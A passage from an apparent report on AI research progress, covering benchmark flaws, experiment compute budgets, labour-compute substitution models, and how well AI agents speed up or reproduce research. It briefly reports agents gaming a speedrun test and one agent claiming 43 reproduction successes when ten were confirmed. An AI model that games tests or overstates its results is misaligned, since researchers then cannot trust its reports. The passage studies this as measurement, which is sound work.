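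Researchers also can't tell whether a change has helped when every model scores close to zero. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months, so researchers had little time to compare several versions of a method on it. ImageNet, by contrast, still ranked image-recognition methods reliably after a decade of reuse.

Flawed benchmarks delay research in several ways. A researcher may drop a good change because the tests rejected its correct answers, or spend weeks on failures caused by the benchmark rather than the model. If the solutions were in a model's training data, its developers may credit a new method for gains that came from memorization. At least 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 16%, were faulty, which is far more than the few percentage points that often separate leading models.

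Replacing a test takes a lot of skilled work. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI hired 93 software developers and had three of them examine each of 1,699 candidate problems. If each examination took half an hour, the work took about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The developers still missed many of the faults that OpenAI found later.

At the prices Barber and Denain report for training tasks, 500 new tasks would cost $100,000 to $1 million, or perhaps $10 million if all were as difficult as the most expensive software tasks. Someone would then have to check them, which requires more expertise with each generation of models. One interviewee thought that the people who create widely used benchmarks are probably also the best at creating training tasks. Public benchmark projects therefore compete for these people with companies that can pay much more.

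The NanoGPT speedrun has lasted longer, partly because it measures time instead of the share of correct answers. It has no 100% mark, and results are harder to improve by memorisation. But the gains have become very small, and the speedrun tests only one part of AI research.

### The end of Papers with Code

Researchers also lost a convenient way to find the results they need to beat when Meta closed its Papers with Code site in July 2025. The catalogue, which Koch and colleagues used in their study of datasets, listed the best published scores for thousands of tasks and linked them to papers and code. Hugging Face worked with Meta to launch a replacement, Trending Papers, which highlights popular papers and links to their code but did not include the old score tables at launch.

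Leaderboards for individual tests still exist, including those of Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation. These organisations run many of the models themselves, so their scores are more comparable than figures copied from papers, which often came from different set-ups. But their leaderboards mainly cover the leading language models. A researcher working on a less popular task has to search the literature for the best baseline, and may miss it.

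## AI agents as researchers and the limit set by experiment compute, 2024–2026

By 2026 an AI agent could write the code for an experiment, run it, read the result and plan the next one. In the first section's formula, agents raise the number of trials a group can set up, but not the number it has the compute to run. How much they speed up research therefore depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips.

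### Where research compute goes

Leading AI companies use far more compute on experiments than on training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% went to work such as test runs, basic research and generating artificial training data. These figures combine press reports of OpenAI's total spending with Epoch AI's own estimate of what each final run cost. The 90% also includes any large models that OpenAI trained but never released.

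Spending on experiments can rise even when the final training run costs less. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025.

Few groups can compete at this level. At $2 per GPU-hour, the group in the first section spends $4,000 a month on its 2,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI's budget in 2024 averaged more than $400 million a month, about 100,000 times as much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts even Anthropic well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, and reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026.

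A poorer company can save money by copying what a richer one has found to work, but in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. The poorer company has to work out which details matter and then train a new model, which might take three months, while the richer company moves on. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of experimenting.

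### What it costs to test one innovation

Many successful ideas needed only a tiny fraction of such budgets. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the main training of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used for all the models in the paper that introduced it.

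Developing the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including the variants its inventors tried. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, took 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no compute, since they were mostly faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers could check that the answers matched without training a whole model. These methods could still require a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a way of dividing a training run among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100 GPUs.

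Among innovations that took substantial compute, the amount used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 280,000 hours on an H100 running at full speed, or more than eleven years of computing on the monthly budget given in the first section.

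Barnett also calculated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if the law had limited compute to the amount used to train GPT-2, or limited hardware to eight H100s. He concludes that such limits would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His totals leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that a method works on large models. If only one attempt in 35 succeeds, as with Karpathy's agent, and each uses the same amount of compute, the whole search takes 35 times the compute of the successful experiment. But researchers with less compute would probably have designed experiments that needed less of it. His figures therefore measure the compute researchers used, which may be more or less than they needed.

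### Two models of labour and compute

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. Let $L$ be research labour, counting both people and agents, $K$ experiment compute, and $Y$ the speed of algorithmic progress, with all three equal to 1 today. In the more optimistic model, output grows with the square root of the two inputs multiplied together:

$$Y = \sqrt{K \times L}$$

With $K$ fixed at 1, 100 times the labour gives $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times the speed. Returns diminish, but there is no ceiling.

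This formula has the same form as Douglas and Verstyuk's, but with exponents of 0.5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for labour, based on labour's share of American research spending. With that exponent, 100 times the labour gives about 25 times the speed.

In the more pessimistic model, people and compute replace each other less easily. It has a constant elasticity of substitution, $s$. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use $s$% more compute per researcher. With equal weights on the two inputs,

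$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{s-1}{s}$$

When $s$ is below 1, $\rho$ is negative, so $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as $L$ grows. With $K = 1$, only the first term remains:

$$Y_{\max} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho} = 2^{\,s/(1-s)}$$

For $s = 0.5$, the exponent is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so unlimited labour can at most double the speed. For $s = 0.8$, the exponent is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the ceiling is $2^4 = 16$. As $s$ approaches 1, the ceiling disappears and the formula becomes the square root. At $s = 0$, the formula becomes a hard minimum like the one in the first section.

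| Labour, with compute fixed | Speed, square root | Speed, s = 0.8 | Speed, s = 0.7 | Speed, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.41× | 1.39× | 1.38× | 1.33× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.7× | 2.4× | 1.8× |
| 100× | 10× | 5.3× | 3.7× | 1.98× |
| 10,000× | 100× | 10.9× | 4.8× | 2.0× |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 16× | 5.0× | 2× |

The ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so a company that doubles its chips also doubles its maximum speed. The ceiling also depends on the weights. For $s = 0.8$, it falls from 16 to about 4 if compute's weight is 0.7 instead of 0.5, and rises to more than 120 if the weight is 0.3. Knowing $s$ exactly would therefore not be enough to determine how much agents can speed up research.

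### Two answers from the same company data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate $s$ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected wages, staff numbers, GPU prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 yearly observations in all. They then measured how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

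Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute and that compute sets no ceiling on research progress. But researchers may need a certain number of experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than a given amount of compute. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growth of those models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is below the range the theory allows but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

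An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 100 times as much per researcher. Since 100 is the square of 10, $s = 2$. If the largest models also grow 100-fold, a near-full-size experiment uses 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. Companies still run the same number of these experiments per researcher, which gives $s = 0$.

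Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, adding model size to the analysis should not have changed the result. It did, which counts against the first version, but the second has worse data. Their only figure for how companies divide compute between research and training was a press report that OpenAI's ratio was 1 to 3 in 2024. They applied it to every company and year, which in effect assumes that the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run never changed.

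The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated, and another method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89. Only a value below 1 implies a ceiling, which would be about 330 in this case with equal weights. Whitfill and Wu nonetheless describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check.

### Does the limit bind early or late?

The dispute matters most for a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms ever faster without new hardware. Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that limited compute would stop this process early. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research is similar, they argue, the acceleration would end before algorithms became ten times as efficient. The table's ceiling for that value is five times today's speed. Progress would slow further as easy ideas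 ran out and each new one took more experiments to find.

Tom Davidson makes the opposing case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He says economists' estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while people who argue that compute will be a bottleneck apply them to increases of many thousandfold. He adds that the estimates measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median, and their median answer was six times.

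Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each one takes. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of these. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell sharply because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips.

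This is good evidence that researchers can learn from relatively small models. It doesn't show what happens when compute stops growing, because total experiment compute rose throughout those years. By Barnett's figures, researchers also used more compute per innovation. Small experiments may also miss some of the most valuable methods, because Gundlach and colleagues measured gains that depend on scale, as discussed earlier.

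Davidson considers a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible. Unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the software, and manufacturing offers few comparable opportunities. He thinks $s$ probably lies between 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 times today's speed or higher, but this range is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers rather than a measurement. He gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could have the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

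Davidson also claims that the exact value within his range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but it matters sooner under his own formula. With 1,000 times the labour, progress would be about 10 times as fast at $s = 0.83$ and 32 times as fast at $s = 1$.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for experiments to settle the question. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests cheaper options, such as using AI agents instead of people, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

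Doubling the labour is too small a change for such a test. In the table above, it gives a speed between 1.33 and 1.41 for every value of $s$ shown, and research output varies too much for a difference that small to be detected. With 100 times the labour, the predicted speeds range from 2 to 10. A company cannot hire 100 times as many researchers for a trial, but it can run 100 times as many agents, if they are good enough to stand in for researchers.

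### What companies report about their own agents

AI companies report large effects on their own research. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 alongside its model Claude Mythos Preview, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Only 4 of 18 respondents thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times.

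Anthropic has measured judgement as well as coding. When it compared decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth shows how quickly its researchers have adopted agents, but it doesn't measure how much the agents achieve.

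Agents running inside a company now compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI has not published what share the 100-fold growth started from, so outsiders can't tell how much compute the growth takes from experiments.

### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun described in the previous section allows a more direct comparison, because outsiders know roughly how much work people put into it. In July 2026 METR used it to measure an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

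METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors recalled how long they had spent on six of their records, and a language model estimated the effort behind the others from the code. From these figures, METR estimated that each 1% reduction in training time took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The estimate excludes much of the time contributors spent discussing ideas and all the work behind any papers they drew on.

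METR then let six models work on the record from March 2026, with 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 each over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR reran the code, so their horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest reduction, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%.

These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If human work costs $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

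The speedrun's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes he would accept. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by examining how long each training step took. But he described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it unlikely to help with other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them different combinations of a few settings. Some changes exploited the test, for example by stopping the training of part of the network just before the network reached the target.

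Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, which would be $7,000–9,000 for an agent that used its full $10,000. The two contributors had each spent $3,000–4,000 on GPUs for all their records, 25 in total, and usually tested ideas on a single GPU. One of them told METR that the "bottleneck was ideas, not compute". METR thinks a better set-up would waste less, but doubts that it would increase the agents' largest gains.

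Karpathy's agent and the system behind Recursive's speedrun record of June 2026 found bigger improvements. Google DeepMind says its AlphaEvolve agent found changes that cut the training time of its language models by 1%, a modest gain on a far more expensive job. The gains vary partly because the starting points differed. By March 2026, contestants had already removed most of the speedrun's training time, in a few cases with help from agents.

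### Repeating other people's experiments

Much research involves running a known method correctly rather than inventing a new one. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can reproduce results from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. For each paper, they chose one published number that supported its main claim and set a limit on GPU time. Four agents each attempted every paper once. Another language model checked the logs and outputs to see whether the agent had really obtained the number, and it mostly agreed with human graders.

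| What the paper's researchers had released | What the agent had to do | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run it | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code and train the model | 15% |

The agents reproduced 73 results in 400 attempts. They used only 18% of the GPU time available to them, so lack of compute was not the main reason for failure. On the papers with the largest allowance, 96 GPU-hours each, they used 6% of that time and succeeded once in 48 attempts.

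The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was to write a whole method without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. Agents also judged their own work badly. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the checker confirmed ten.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the best agents of 2026 might do much better. Nobody attempted the same papers by hand for comparison. In 76 cases the agent followed the method faithfully but got a different number, which may be due to the paper or to chance. Earlier, Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using their code and succeeded with 162, or 64%. His papers and working time were different, but his success rate was much higher than 15%.

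Checking is also a problem for agents that produce entire papers. MLReplicate, another benchmark that Salunkhe and colleagues discuss, collected 45 manuscripts from six automated research systems. Software reviewers accepted ten of them, but 59% of the human reviews of those ten reported invented or unsupported claims. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments but still decide themselves which results to trust.

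In both the speedrun and the reproduction test, the agents ran short of good ideas or made mistakes before they ran out of compute. These were small experiments. If agents get better at planning and checking, and companies use them on larger models, experiment compute may become a tighter limit than the agents' abilities.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Better AI systems speed up the research that produces the next ones, but each new improvement may also be harder to find. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors compare the two effects in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stayed the same. Their condition is

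$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ the growth rate of research effort, including people, experiments and agents. The gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities is $u$. The figure 6.5 comes from the relation between compute and capability, and implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

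Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so $g_A / g_R = 1$. Then $u$ must exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown a clear benefit for engineers. If researchers have become four times as productive since then, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain is $4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$ per point. To reach 15%, they would have to be more than nine times as productive.

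The true gain is probably below 9%. People tend to overestimate such effects, and making researchers four times as productive speeds up research by less than a factor of four if experiments still take as long. Under the square-root model, research would be twice as fast, a gain of about 4% per point. However, the gain per point has probably been increasing, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out reaching the threshold soon.

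The threshold is just as uncertain. Ho's best guess, cited in the earlier section on measuring progress, was that efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure, $g_A / g_R$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate but above the 4% one. Companies could narrow this range by publishing how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and agents, as Cunningham and colleagues ask them to do.

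Growth in the models' scores alone doesn't show whether the threshold has been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives a similar condition, points out that improvements can start to reinforce each other before progress visibly accelerates. Progress can also be fast without this reinforcement, for instance because companies keep buying more chips.

An acceleration could also be short-lived. Suppose half the compute used in training goes to parts of the software that agents can optimise, and half to parts they can't improve. Even if agents eliminated the first half, training would only become twice as efficient. METR's results suggest that agents do best on tasks where tests are quick and need little compute, such as making software faster. These gains may soon run out. Progress could then continue only if agents also learned to improve the design of large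 models, which takes bigger experiments.

More revenue could pay for those experiments and so weaken the compute limit without changing $s$. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that the leading developers can't keep expanding at their recent pace unless the world builds computing capacity faster. Investment in AI hardware and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks speeding it up further would take dramatic changes in the economy.
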